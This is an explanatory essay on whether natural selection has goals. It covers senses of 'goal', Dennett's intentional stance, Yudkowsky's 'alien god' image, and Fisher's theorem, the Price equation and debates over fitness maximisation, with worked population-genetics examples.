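# Whether evolution has goals, and how far an unfamiliar optimiser's aims can be read from what it does

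## What it means to ask whether evolution has goals

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits spread through or disappear from a population because their bearers leave more or fewer offspring than others. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace announced the idea in 1858. It explains how intricate parts such as the eye arose without a designer. Biology teachers warn students that evolution has no goal, yet hardly anyone, including biologists, manages to talk about evolution without using the language of purpose.

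Foxes and rabbits show why it is awkward to ask whether evolution has goals. A fox has jaws that tear and legs that run down prey, while a rabbit has legs that help it escape foxes. Each animal looks designed for a purpose, but their apparent purposes conflict. If there is a purpose here, it might belong to the fox, to the genes that build foxes, or to natural selection itself, which would then have to aim both at catching rabbits and at helping them escape. Or the word "purpose" may be misleading in all of these cases.

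### How natural selection works

Darwin used wolves as an example. Wolves vary in leg length, and those with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. If leg length runs in families, their cubs will also have long legs and breed more, until most wolves have long legs. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the argument to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in this respect. These conditions are enough for wolves and most other creatures, but philosophers have found cases they miss. For example, a variant that leaves no more offspring than its rivals but breeds twice as fast will also spread.

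What parents pass on is mostly genes. Biologists call the alternative versions of a gene its alleles, and a wolf carries two copies of most genes, one from each parent. Take a gene with two alleles, *A* and *a*, whose frequencies in the population are $p$ and $q$. Write $w_D$ for the fitness of animals with two copies of *A*, $w_H$ for those with one of each, and $w_R$ for those with two copies of *a*. The frequency of *A* in the next generation is then

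$$p' = \frac{w_D p^2 + w_H pq}{w_D p^2 + 2 w_H pq + w_R q^2}$$

The top line is the share of copies of *A* that are passed on, and the bottom line is the total for both alleles. If *A* starts at 10 per cent and the three kinds of animal have fitnesses of 1.2, 1.1 and 1, the formula gives 10.9 per cent for the next generation. When the formula is applied repeatedly, *A* passes 50 per cent after about 24 generations and 90 per cent after about 49. The next frequency depends on the present ones and the three fitness values, and no term in the formula stands for a future state of the population.

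"Fitness" here means the expected number of offspring, or of copies, that a variant leaves, usually relative to its rivals, not its health or strength. If it meant the number actually left, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing, which is what opponents of Darwin's theory have long alleged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology answer that fitness is a disposition, like fragility. A well-equipped wolf can be fit but have bad luck and die without cubs, just as a fragile glass may never break.

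### Function, tendency and representation

The zoologist Ernst Mayr listed several reasons why biologists distrust talk of purpose. Two of them are that it seems to put effects before causes, as if seeing had brought about the eye, and that it attributes minds to things that have none. How far these objections hold depends on what someone means by "goal", and people use the word in at least three ways.

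Sometimes they mean a function, which is what a part is for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function. Many philosophers distinguish functions from side effects by looking at history. Hearts exist today because the hearts of earlier animals pumped blood and so kept those animals alive. Natural selection did not favour hearts for their noise, as Garson (2008) points out in *Function and Teleology*. On this account, the cause comes before the effect and no mind is involved. The account also allows that a defective heart still has the function of pumping even when it fails to pump.

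One objection to the historical account of function is that William Harvey wrote in 1616 that the heart's chief function was to pump blood, though he had never heard of natural selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), Ruth Millikan, who helped develop the historical account, replies that "function" is a theoretical term of modern biology, so an analysis of the everyday concept is beside the point. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) raises a different objection, that a person's heart is supposed to pump that person's blood, and what ancestral hearts did with ancestral blood cannot be its goal. This seems right about goals but fairly harmless to the account of functions, since the history explains why hearts exist without giving any particular heart a goal.

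"Goal" can also mean an outcome that a system tends to reach in spite of disturbance. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose work Okasha (2022) reviews in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, looked for two features: plasticity, which is reaching the outcome from different starting points and by different routes, and persistence, which is getting back on course after a disturbance. The human body keeps the water content of its blood at about 90 per cent in this way. But a marble in a bowl also shows both features, since it reaches the bottom wherever it starts and however often someone nudges it. Nagel added a further condition to exclude such cases. Okasha thinks no version of this approach has managed to exclude them while also picking out a single goal for each process. He suspects that tadpoles turning into frogs and salmon swimming home may have little in common except that both seem goal-directed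 to people. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree with partly independent components, so a marble could have a little of it and a salmon much more.

A behaviour's function can differ from the result it tends to produce. Some freshwater plankton rise and sink during the day to keep the light around them roughly constant, and an experimenter can confirm this by using artificial lamps to make them move. Light itself probably does them little good. Okasha thinks the advantage more likely has to do with something associated with light, such as the risk from predators. Someone who watched only the behaviour would identify its target correctly but be wrong about why plankton behave that way.

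In the last sense, which is closest to ordinary human use, an animal has a goal if some state of its mind represents an outcome and helps to cause what it does. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test in which an experimenter teaches a rat to press a lever for food, then conditions it to dislike the food. If the rat stops pressing, it was apparently pressing to get the food, and if it continues, it is acting from habit. Dickinson also required that the animal be able to learn when a different action starts to produce the reward, and he argued that rats meet both requirements. Behaviour can look clever without involving a goal in this sense. Experiments found no planning in the long detours that *Portia* spiders make to reach their prey, although the spiders seem to survey the ground carefully first and lose sight of the prey on the way. The spider turns one way or another according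 to whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view, and this rule takes it round the obstacle.

### Predicting without looking inside

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered how an observer might best predict a system's behaviour, leaving aside what is inside the system. He described three strategies, or stances. An observer who takes the physical stance works from the object's actual condition and the laws of nature, and might predict, for example, that a branch will break when the snow comes. An observer who takes the design stance assumes that each part will do its job. A typist can predict that the bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin without knowing how the bell works, but the prediction fails if the typewriter is broken.

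Dennett's example of the intentional stance is a chess computer. Even in 1971, the best chess computers were too complicated for their own designers to predict from the program. An opponent can predict the computer's moves better by asking which move would be most rational, given the goal of checkmate, the rules, and what the machine has registered about the board. This treats the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The method fails where the program has weaknesses, but it works often enough to be useful, which is all Dennett requires of it. He thought there was no need to worry about whether the computer *really* has beliefs, because calling something an intentional system means only that one can explain and predict it in this way.

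This is generous enough to include a thermostat, which can be described as wanting the room at 65 degrees, perceiving that it is colder, and thinking that closing the switch will help. Anyone who knows about the switch learns nothing from that description. But an animal may look for food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, doubts that physiology would ever show what all those movements have in common, whereas "it is looking for food" does so at once. When someone says what natural selection "wants", we can fairly ask by the same standard whether the statement identifies any pattern that an account of alleles and their frequencies would leave out.

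### Whose goal

Organisms are the most familiar candidates for having goals. Biologists say that a cactus grows spines to keep animals from eating it, but they don't mean that the cactus intends this. A few writers go further and claim that every organism, even one without a nervous system, has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that natural selection cannot explain. *Biological agency* (2025) rejects that view as theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology.

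Others start with the gene rather than the organism. Richard Dawkins called genes "replicators", things that get copied, and organisms the "vehicles" that carry them. Some traits do make more sense from this starting point. In certain flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (small bodies in the cell with DNA of their own) make the plant male-sterile. Mitochondria generally pass to the next generation through the seed and not through pollen, so genes that stop pollen production lose nothing by it and can gain. It would be odd to call male sterility a goal of the plant. Robert Wilson, reviewing Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, doubts that such cases force us to attribute goals to genes instead of organisms. In the red fire ant, he notes, workers that carry a certain allele kill queens that lack it. One can credit the allele with the goal of eliminating its rival, but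 whole ants do the killing, and Wilson sees no clear reason why the ants should not have the goal instead.

The selecting process itself is another candidate for having goals. People have it in mind when they say, for example, that evolution was trying to produce intelligence or that it looks after the survival of the species. Okasha defends treating organisms as if they were agents, but thinks that treating the process this way often leads to confusion.

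Most of the confusion comes from switching, within a sentence or two, between candidates for having goals or between senses of the word "goal". Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist may explain that they want the queen's offspring reared instead. As Okasha remarks, the bee doesn't really want anything and is responding to its hormones. The biologist's sentence is shorthand for a claim about function, meaning why egg-eating evolved. A reader who misses the shorthand concludes that the bee has a plan. Another, who knows that bees don't plan, concludes that evolution planned for them, but neither conclusion follows from the evidence about egg-eating.

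### An alien god

People can still picture evolution as a helpful spirit that improves species, even after being told it has no mind. In his essay *An Alien God* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human reasoning, tried another way to correct this picture. He supposed that nature did have a designer and asked what that designer would be like, judging by its work.

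If evolution were a single designer, its goals would conflict. Foxes are adapted to catch rabbits, and rabbits to escape them, whereas no one designs a toaster with one part to get electricity to the coils and another to keep it away from them. There are as many evolutions as there are breeding populations, because fox genes become more or less common among foxes, and rabbit genes among rabbits. This also limits the purposes one can expect to find. A gene for rattles can spread only if rattles lead to more copies of that gene among rattlesnakes. The biologist George Williams complained that many people think rattlesnakes have rattles for the benefit of humans, but warning hikers helps to explain the rattle only insofar as it saves snakes from being stepped on.

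The designer would also be indifferent. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. They will have no more offspring, so a quick and painless death would not reduce the number they leave. For the same reason, a gene that provided such a death would have no advantage and would not spread. A human engineer might listen to a plea on the elephants' behalf, but with natural selection, Yudkowsky writes, "There's no one to argue with." He also attributes the backward wiring of the human retina to natural selection's lack of foresight.

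He did not conclude that life is an accident, because although mutations arise at random, which of them spread is not random. He thought theologians such as William Paley, who inferred a watchmaker from a watch, had come closer to the truth than people who believed that mice arose spontaneously from straw. He called evolution Azathoth, after the "blind idiot God" of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories.

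Yudkowsky's image of evolution as an idiot god works well as a corrective, but it has limits. The argument from foxes and rabbits counts against a single designer with one purpose for all of nature, but it leaves open whether selection among foxes alone has a target. The elephant example suggests that preventing suffering is no part of any such target. Calling evolution a god, even an idiot one, also brings back the idea of a single designer, which Yudkowsky had just argued against.

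### The two questions

Nearly everyone agrees that evolution has no goals if a goal has to be something that a mind represents. The disagreement is about the weaker senses of "goal", and whether they apply to the process of selection or only to the organisms and genes it produces.

The other, wider question is how much an observer can learn about an optimiser's aims from what it makes and does, if the optimiser does not work like a human mind. An optimiser, or optimisation process, is any process that reliably produces outcomes ranking high on some ordering, whether or not it has a mind. Natural selection is one example.

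Dennett was hopeful about at least one version of this. He imagined travellers who reach a distant planet and find things that move, multiply and react to events but may otherwise be nothing like humans. If the travellers have reason to think that natural selection has been at work, they can assume that the creatures mostly respond in ways that help them survive and propagate. They can work out what is dangerous and useful to such bodies, estimate which goals would serve the creatures best, and then ascribe beliefs and desires to predict their behaviour. Dennett admitted that this reasoning is circular, since the desires one ascribes depend on the beliefs one ascribes, and vice versa. But the regularity of the behaviour, the creatures' evident needs, and the assumption that selection has designed them well all limit which ascriptions are plausible. Travellers who did not know what kind of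 process had produced the creatures could not rely on that assumption, and would lose much of their basis for saying what the creatures need.

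## What natural selection increases

If natural selection among foxes has a target, some quantity ought to rise as selection continues. Fitness is the obvious candidate. Behavioural ecology textbooks commonly state that natural selection maximises fitness, and ecologists build models on that assumption. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, reports that most population geneticists, who study mathematically how gene frequencies change, doubt that anyone can justify that assumption.

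### A single gene

Bacteria make the simplest case, because each cell carries one copy of each gene and reproduces by dividing. Suppose a population has $N$ cells, of which a fraction $p$ carry allele *A* and the rest carry allele *B*. Each cell with *A* leaves $w_A$ descendants on average, and each cell with *B* leaves $w_B$. The next generation then has $N p w_A$ cells with *A*, out of $N[p w_A + (1-p) w_B]$ cells in all. The expression in square brackets is the mean fitness, $\bar w$, so the new frequency of *A* is

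$$p' = \frac{p\,w_A}{\bar w}$$

An allele becomes more common whenever its fitness is above the average. Suppose half the cells carry *A* and have fitness 1.1, while the rest have fitness 1.0. Mean fitness is then 1.05, and the new frequency of *A* is 0.55/1.05, or about 0.524. Since more cells now have the higher fitness, the mean rises to about 1.0524.

The size of this gain depends on how much the cells differ. Each cell's fitness is 0.05 away from the mean, so the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.0025. Dividing by the mean of 1.05 gives 0.0024, which is the gain. The same relation holds for any number of alleles, provided that each one's fitness stays fixed:

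$$\bar w' - \bar w = \frac{\sum_i p_i w_i^2}{\bar w} - \bar w = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w}$$

A variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness never falls in this model. It stops rising when all the cells have the same fitness. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the same result and adds two limits. Without mutation, the population cannot become fitter than the fittest type it started with. Mutation can make offspring less fit than their parents, so the mean is sure to rise only if mutation rates are very low.

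### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

George Price, who worked at University College London, found an equation for the change in the average of any trait, under any system of inheritance. Write $z$ for the trait and $\Delta z$ for the difference between a parent and the average of its offspring. Then

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

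The covariance measures how much the trait and fitness vary together, and biologists call that part of the equation the selection term. The rest is the transmission term. Suppose half the wolves in a population have legs 60 cm long and a fitness of 1.0, and half have legs 70 cm long and a fitness of 1.1. The selection term is the covariance, 0.25, divided by the mean fitness, 1.05, so selection adds about 0.24 cm to the average leg length. If poor feeding also leaves every cub with legs 0.2 cm shorter than its parents', the transmission term is −0.2 cm and the average leg length grows by only about 0.04 cm.

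If the trait $z$ is fitness itself, the selection term is the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness, as with the bacteria, so it is never negative. But the transmission term can have either sign, and it matters whenever offspring differ in fitness from their parents.

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher had published a similar result in 1930 as his "fundamental theorem of natural selection". It states that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness, and Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. He did not divide by the mean, which *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) attributes to his measuring fitness as an instantaneous rate of growth rather than as offspring per generation. By "genetic variance" he meant what geneticists now call additive variance. To find it, one fits a straight line that predicts each individual's fitness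 from its number of copies of an allele. The slope is the allele's average effect, and the additive variance is the variance in fitness that the line accounts for.

For forty years most readers took Fisher to be describing the whole change in mean fitness, and population geneticists produced counterexamples. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that they had misread him. Fisher meant only the change that comes from shifting allele frequencies while each allele's average effect stays as it was. If $b_i$ is the average effect of allele $i$ and $V_A$ the additive variance, the theorem for separate generations is

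$$\Delta_{NS}\,\bar w = \sum_i b_i\,(p_i' - p_i) = \frac{V_A}{\bar w}$$

Fisher counted everything else as a change in the environment, including crowding, new competitors and even the way genes interact. On this reading the theorem is correct and very general, but weaker than it sounds. Selection improves a species for conditions that then change, partly because of selection itself. Price concluded that mean fitness is "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase". He thought the theorem less important than Fisher had supposed and hoped someone would find a version with a fixed standard of fitness.

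### Selection that lowers fitness

The prisoner's dilemma shows how fitness can fall. In this game, two players each cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Suppose these payoffs are numbers of offspring, and individuals inherit their behaviour and meet at random. The players don't have to be capable of choice, so a microbe that releases an enzyme which also digests food for its neighbours would count as a cooperator.

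If a fraction $p$ of the population cooperates, a cooperator has a fitness of $3p$ and a defector has $5p + (1-p)$, which is $1 + 4p$. Defectors are ahead by $1 + p$, whatever the mixture, so they always spread. Mean fitness is

$$\bar w = p(3p) + (1-p)(1+4p) = 1 + 3p - p^2$$

which is 3 when everyone cooperates and 1 when no one does. A population that starts with 90 per cent cooperators has fewer than 1 per cent after eight generations, and its mean fitness has gone from 2.89 to about 1.02. Selection is the only process at work in this model. There is no mutation and no bad luck.

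Fisher's theorem still holds. In the first generation, cooperators have a fitness of 2.7 and defectors 4.6, and the variance in fitness divided by the mean is 0.112. Mean fitness would rise by that amount if cooperators and defectors kept those fitnesses. But everyone now meets more defectors, which lowers mean fitness by 0.187, so overall it falls by about 0.075.

Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, defends Fisher's decision to credit selection with only the gain, mainly because selection has no foresight. The new mixture affects everyone's fitness only after selection has acted, so he does not count that effect as part of selection. He also gives examples in which mean fitness is a poor guide to selection. In one, three genotypes make up 20, 40 and 40 per cent of a population and have fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9. Mean fitness rises by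 0.0074 in a year if individuals mate at random, and by 0.0220 if they fertilise themselves. The allele frequencies change by the same amount either way, and Fisher's component is 0.0114 in both cases. The difference between that and the total change comes from how the alleles pair up. In another example, limited space keeps a population at a constant size, so mean fitness, counted in surviving offspring, is always 1, yet adaptation continues.

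Birch doesn't accept that Fisher's component is the effect of selection. Selection changes the allele frequencies, which change the average effects, so selection causes some of the change that Fisher assigned to the environment. The theorem can be read as describing selection "in a constant environment", with the other genes counted as part of the environment. But Birch thinks this qualified claim is empty in a case like the prisoner's dilemma, where selection cannot act without changing that environment. Even *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, which is sympathetic to Fisher, calls his identification of additive variance with the effect of selection "not quite right".

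Birch's argument about the prisoner's dilemma seems stronger, since it would be odd to say that selection had nothing to do with the population's decline. But the disagreement matters less than it might for whether selection has a target, because Grafen agrees that the standard of fitness keeps changing. Grafen thinks biologists should embrace this, since the world that organisms adapt to changes too. When each improvement is judged by a different standard, the improvements need not add up to progress by any one standard.

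Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, doubts that mean fitness was ever worth tracking. He gives a similar example, in which selfishness spreads and everyone suffers. Anyone who expected selection to raise the population's average fitness would wrongly predict more selflessness, while anyone who expected each individual to look after its own fitness would correctly predict more selfishness. In his view, the population geneticists had refuted the idea that adaptation is for the good of the species and mistaken this for a refutation of fitness maximisation.

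### Selection that goes round in circles

Selection leads to a fixed end point in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in rock-paper-scissors. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported a natural example of rock-paper-scissors in 1996, in the side-blotched lizards of California. Orange-throated males are aggressive, hold large territories and take females from blue-throated males. Yellow-throated males resemble females and sneak matings in the orange males' territories, which are too large to guard well. Blue males stay close to their mates and drive the yellow ones off. Each type does well when the type it beats is common, and over about six years the most common colour went from blue to orange to yellow and back to blue.

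Suppose that in a population playing rock-paper-scissors, the winner of each contest leaves three offspring and the loser one, while players who draw leave two each. If 60 per cent of the population plays rock and 20 per cent plays each of the others, paper has a fitness of 2.4, rock 2.0 and scissors 1.6. Paper spreads, which favours scissors, and the spread of scissors then favours rock. Mean fitness stays at exactly 2 throughout because every contest produces four offspring between two players.

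In the continuous-time version of this game, the population returns to exactly the mixture of types it started with. Any quantity that depends only on that mixture must therefore return to its starting value, so it cannot increase throughout the cycle. This applies to mean fitness and to any other definition of fitness based only on the mixture.

### Genes that spread while harming their carriers

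In the examples so far, each type spread because its bearers had more offspring than their rivals. In sexual species, an allele can also spread by getting into more than its share of the offspring. Normally a parent passes each of its two alleles to about half of its offspring. House mice sometimes carry a variant stretch of chromosome 17 called the *t*-haplotype. A male with one copy passes it to 90 per cent or more of his young, because it impairs the sperm that lack it. Biologists call such cases meiotic drive. In many strains, embryos with two copies of the *t*-haplotype die.

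Suppose males with one copy of the haplotype pass it to 90 per cent of their young and females to the usual 50 per cent. The average is 70 per cent, so while the haplotype is rare, each generation has 1.4 times as many copies as the last. It would spread even if carriers had a quarter fewer young than other mice. If carriers are otherwise healthy and all embryos with two copies die, it spreads until two thirds of adults carry it and one embryo in five dies. Wild mice carry it less often than this simple model predicts.

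Fisher's theorem doesn't cover this case, as Price noted, because its derivation assumes that alleles get a fair chance of entering sperm and eggs. Drive also breaks the unity of purpose that some philosophers require to treat an organism as an agent. If selection on the haplotype increases anything, it increases the haplotype's number of copies, and only until embryo deaths balance its advantage.

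### When selection does maximise something

The textbook claim that natural selection increases mean fitness is true under some conditions. Birch lists them for a sexual species: only one gene affects fitness, mating is random, the genotypes differ only in survival, and their fitnesses do not depend on how common they are. Mean fitness then rises until it reaches a maximum, which may be only local. The claim can fail when two genes interact. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran built a two-gene model in which mean fitness falls and the population settles at a point that is not even a local maximum. This can happen because a parent's fitness can depend on a particular combination of genes, which sexual reproduction breaks up.

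Even where the rule holds, most individuals may lack the fittest genotype. People with one copy of the sickle-cell allele resist malaria, while those with two copies have a serious disease. Suppose, for illustration, that fitness is 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.2 with two. Selection takes the allele to a frequency of 11 per cent, where mean fitness is about 0.91, the highest that random mating allows. Yet only a fifth of the population has the fittest genotype, because parents with one copy each also have children with none or two. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, every individual ends up with the best available response to the others, but mean fitness is as low as it can go. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, accordingly treat maximisation by individuals and by populations as separate topics.

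Luck can weaken selection too. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) models a population in which individuals inherit a genetic fitness but selection acts on a noisy signal of it. Selection reliably keeps the best genotypes when moderate numbers fail to breed, but when very few breed, those that do tend to be the luckiest, and the population adapts less well. The paper compares this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people try hard to maximise it.

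Some games, called potential games, also have a single function that rises whenever players switch to a better strategy. This function is called the potential. The clearest biological case is when partners always share the payoff equally, so whatever benefits one benefits the other. The potential is then half the mean fitness, and selection raises both.

The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game as well. If $q$ is the frequency of defectors, their advantage is $2 - q$, and adding this advantage up as they spread gives

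$$\Phi(q) = 2q - \tfrac{1}{2}q^2$$

which rises from 0 to 1.5 while mean fitness drops from 3 to 1. So selection does push something upwards here, but that something is only a running total of the defectors' advantage. One can construct such a function for any game with two strategies. It fails for rock-paper-scissors, where adding up the advantages around a full circle gives a different total from the one at the start.

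The computer scientists and biologists Erick Chastain, Adi Livnat, Christos Papadimitriou and Umesh Vazirani found another such quantity in *Algorithms, Games, and Evolution* (2014). They studied sexual populations under weak selection and treated the genes as players in a game, with alleles as their strategies and the organism's fitness as a payoff that all its genes share. They showed that the standard equations for allele frequencies match a known learning algorithm, called multiplicative weights. In each generation, every gene's allele frequencies $x_j$ are the ones that maximise

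$$\sum_j x_j U_j + \frac{1}{s}\,H(x)$$

where $U_j$ is the fitness advantage that allele $j$ has accumulated so far, $s$ is the strength of selection, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of diversity that is largest when all alleles are equally common. The weaker the selection, the more diversity counts. One can check the idea on the bacteria above. Taking the logarithm of fitness as the advantage and setting $s$ to 1, the sum is $x \ln 1.1 + H(x)$, which is largest at $x = 1.1/2.1$, or 0.524, as before.

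This is a real maximum, and it helps explain why sexual populations keep so much variation. It is an odd target, though, because the advantages in the formula lie in the past and each generation adds to them, so the population maximises a slightly different function every time. The result also depends on all the genes sharing one payoff, and the *t*-haplotype does not share it.

### Organisms that act as if they maximise

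Another defence of maximisation concerns individuals instead of the population's average. Selection may produce organisms that behave as if they were trying to maximise some quantity. That quantity can't always be their own number of offspring, because worker bees have few or none and spend their lives helping the queen.

William Hamilton's answer in 1964 was inclusive fitness. To calculate it, start with an individual's own offspring and subtract those it owes to help from others. Then add the extra offspring that its own behaviour gives to others, each multiplied by relatedness, $r$, which measures how much likelier than average the recipient is to share its genes. For full siblings $r$ is usually one half. Gardner derives the rule that follows from the Price equation. A gene for helping has a direct cost $C$ to its bearer. But the bearer's relatives tend to carry the gene too, and to help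 in turn, which is worth $B$ multiplied by $r$. The gene spreads if

$$rB - C > 0$$

which biologists call Hamilton's rule. An animal that gives up one offspring so that a sibling can have three more comes out ahead by half an offspring.

Relatedness can reverse the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma. If each player meets its own type with probability $r$, and a random member of the population otherwise, the fitness of cooperators exceeds that of defectors by $3r - 1 - (1-r)p$, where $p$ is the fraction of cooperators. When $r$ is more than one half, this difference is positive for every $p$, so cooperators take over and mean fitness rises to 3.

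The most ambitious attempt to prove that organisms act as maximisers is Grafen's Formal Darwinism project, which began in 1999. Economists describe a rational agent by a set of options and a quantity that the agent maximises by choosing among them. Grafen described organisms in the same way, with possible traits or behaviours as the options, and connected this description to the Price equation. He used two technical ideas. There is "scope for selection" if some heritable score, real or imaginary, would change its average in the next generation. There is "potential for positive selection" if some available trait would spread were it present. He then proved four links:

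- If every organism has the best available trait, there is neither scope nor potential for selection.
- If all fall short equally, there is potential but no scope.
- If they differ, there is scope, and each allele's frequency changes according to its covariance with the quantity being maximised.
- If there is neither scope nor potential, every organism has the best available trait.

In 2002 Grafen proved the links for an organism's own fitness, and in 2006 he extended them to social behaviour, using inclusive fitness. The proofs assume no mutation, fair inheritance, and fitnesses that do not depend on how common a trait is, so they do not cover the *t*-haplotype or most games.

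Birch objects that the links do not connect optimal organisms with the points where evolution stops. In the sickle-cell case, evolution has stopped, but many people lack the fittest genotype. Conversely, suppose everyone in a population has one copy of each allele, and this is the best genotype. By Grafen's definitions there is neither scope nor potential for selection, but if these individuals mate at random, half their offspring will have an inferior genotype. The links also do not show that selection moves towards an optimum over time. In a rock-paper-scissors case, genes can keep replacing one another with no lasting improvement, and the links do not imply that such cases are rare.

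Okasha and Paternotte add that the ecologists' assumption requires selection to have a wide choice of traits and genetics not to interfere. The links would hold even if neither condition were met, so they can't support the assumption. Okasha and Paternotte suggest using the links to work out what "fitness" should mean. Grafen has described cases like sickle-cell as exceptional but, as they say, the basis for this judgement is unclear. A later paper in the project, *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, proves a version of Fisher's theorem under broader conditions and leaves out explicit results about maximisation.

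The defenders have since narrowed their claim. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) accept that inclusive fitness maximisation is hard to establish in a fully general model, and that counting offspring predicts gene frequencies in a wider range of models. They value inclusive fitness because biologists can use it to work out what a given animal should do. In *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* (2021), they showed that maximisation does occur in models where other researchers had looked for it and not found it, if individuals mix their behaviours at random in certain proportions. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* also calls the idea a useful approximation, and defends it against Fromhage and colleagues, who argue that it fails to predict how organisms behave.

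Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, argues that Fisher's theorem was never meant to predict perfect adaptation and serves to identify whose fitness matters. This more modest claim is easier to believe. A biologist who knows whose fitness matters can work out the best trait for an organism, compare it with what the organism has, and learn something from any mismatch. Birch would also start from the evidence that some traits come close to the best available. Since selection maximises fitness only under special conditions, those conditions probably held while such traits evolved.

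### Recent candidates

Researchers are still looking for a better quantity. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) shows that the change selection makes in each generation gives the largest gain in fitness of any change of the same size, measured as a statistical distance between the old and new populations. Though this resembles optimisation, the paper points out that it follows from the notation alone when the equation is read purely as a description. On that reading, fitness is just how much each type's share has grown, so lightning that happened to kill only the slow rabbits would count as a gain. The result bears on selection only if fitness means expected rather than actual offspring.

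Fisher may have expected a more fundamental quantity than mean fitness to exist. *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic* (2025) proposes one that is a property of the path a population takes. The expected value of this quantity does not decrease, at least when selection is weak.

Bettencourt and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, propose that natural selection increases information. Environments vary, and growth multiplies over generations. Suppose a plant leaves 2 offspring in wet years and 0.4 in dry ones, and the two kinds of year are equally common. It averages 1.2 offspring a year, yet its numbers fall by 20% over one wet and one dry year. A plant that leaves 1.05 every year would eventually replace it. Long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of fitness, which is higher for types whose traits match how often each kind of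 year occurs. Bettencourt and colleagues treat each type as a prediction about the environment and selection as a process that favours better predictions. They conclude that in the long run selection maximises the mutual information between the population and its environment, which is how much one could learn about either by observing the other.

Of the recent proposals, this one comes closest to describing a target, and it fits the common intuition that organisms reflect the places they live in. However, it would not entirely satisfy Price. A population can come to match the pattern of wet and dry years because that pattern lasts long enough. But when the environment consists largely of other evolving organisms, as it does for foxes and rabbits, the pattern to be predicted changes too.

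## How selection searches, and whether it reaches the same results twice

A population can repeatedly reach the same outcomes even if no quantity rises at every step. Nagel's two marks of goal-directed behaviour are plasticity, which means reaching an outcome by whatever route, and persistence, which means reaching it despite disturbance. How far natural selection shows them depends partly on where new traits come from.

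### One step at a time

Selection acts on variants that already exist, and mutation produces them regardless of whether they would be useful. Some mutations are more common than others, but mutations for long legs do not become more common in wolves when longer legs would help them.

Each new variant also has to compete as soon as it appears. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky contrasts this with programming. A programmer can write a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, though none of them may work until the rest are in place. In a population, suppose allele *B* gives a 5 per cent advantage to animals that also carry allele *A*, but none to the others. While only 1 per cent of the population carries *A*, the average advantage of *B* is 0.05 per cent, which barely improves its chances of spreading. Usually *A* has to spread first, because of some advantage of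 its own, before *B* can.

But a population can sometimes get across one useless step, though a long series of them is much less likely. *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* includes a model in which the second mutation arises while the first is still drifting (changing in frequency by chance). This can happen even if the first would have died out on its own.

Different species generally do not share useful mutations. If snakes evolve a better venom, foxes gain nothing from it. Bacteria are a partial exception because they can pick up genes from other species. Even within a population, useful mutations can interfere with each other. Without sex, if two arise in different individuals, one line must displace the other. Sex can bring both together on one chromosome, but this takes time. *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint* (Stephan, 2025)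 uses fruit fly data to estimate that while one strongly favoured mutation spreads, about twenty others could arise on the same chromosome, about seven of them early enough to interfere.

### Chances and speed

Most new alleles die out, including useful ones. Suppose an allele has an advantage $s$, so that each copy leaves $1+s$ copies on average, with the actual number varying at random (as a Poisson distribution). Let $P$ be the chance that a single new copy founds a line that lasts. The line dies out only if none of the copies in the next generation founds a lasting line, which gives

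$$1 - P = e^{-(1+s)P}$$

When $s$ is small, the solution is close to $2s$, a result that the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published in 1927. An allele with a 3 per cent advantage, which is large for a mutation, has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* calculates that more than a third of such alleles disappear in the first generation if the population size is steady. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* tested Haldane's formula by introducing a new allele 200,000 times for each value of $s$ in a simulated population of 250,000. It found that the formula holds for small advantages but overstates the chance for large ones. A beneficial allele is less likely to spread when a few individuals have most of the young. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021), in *Haldane's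 formula in Cannings models*, prove a general version of the formula, which divides $2s$ by the variance in the number of offspring.

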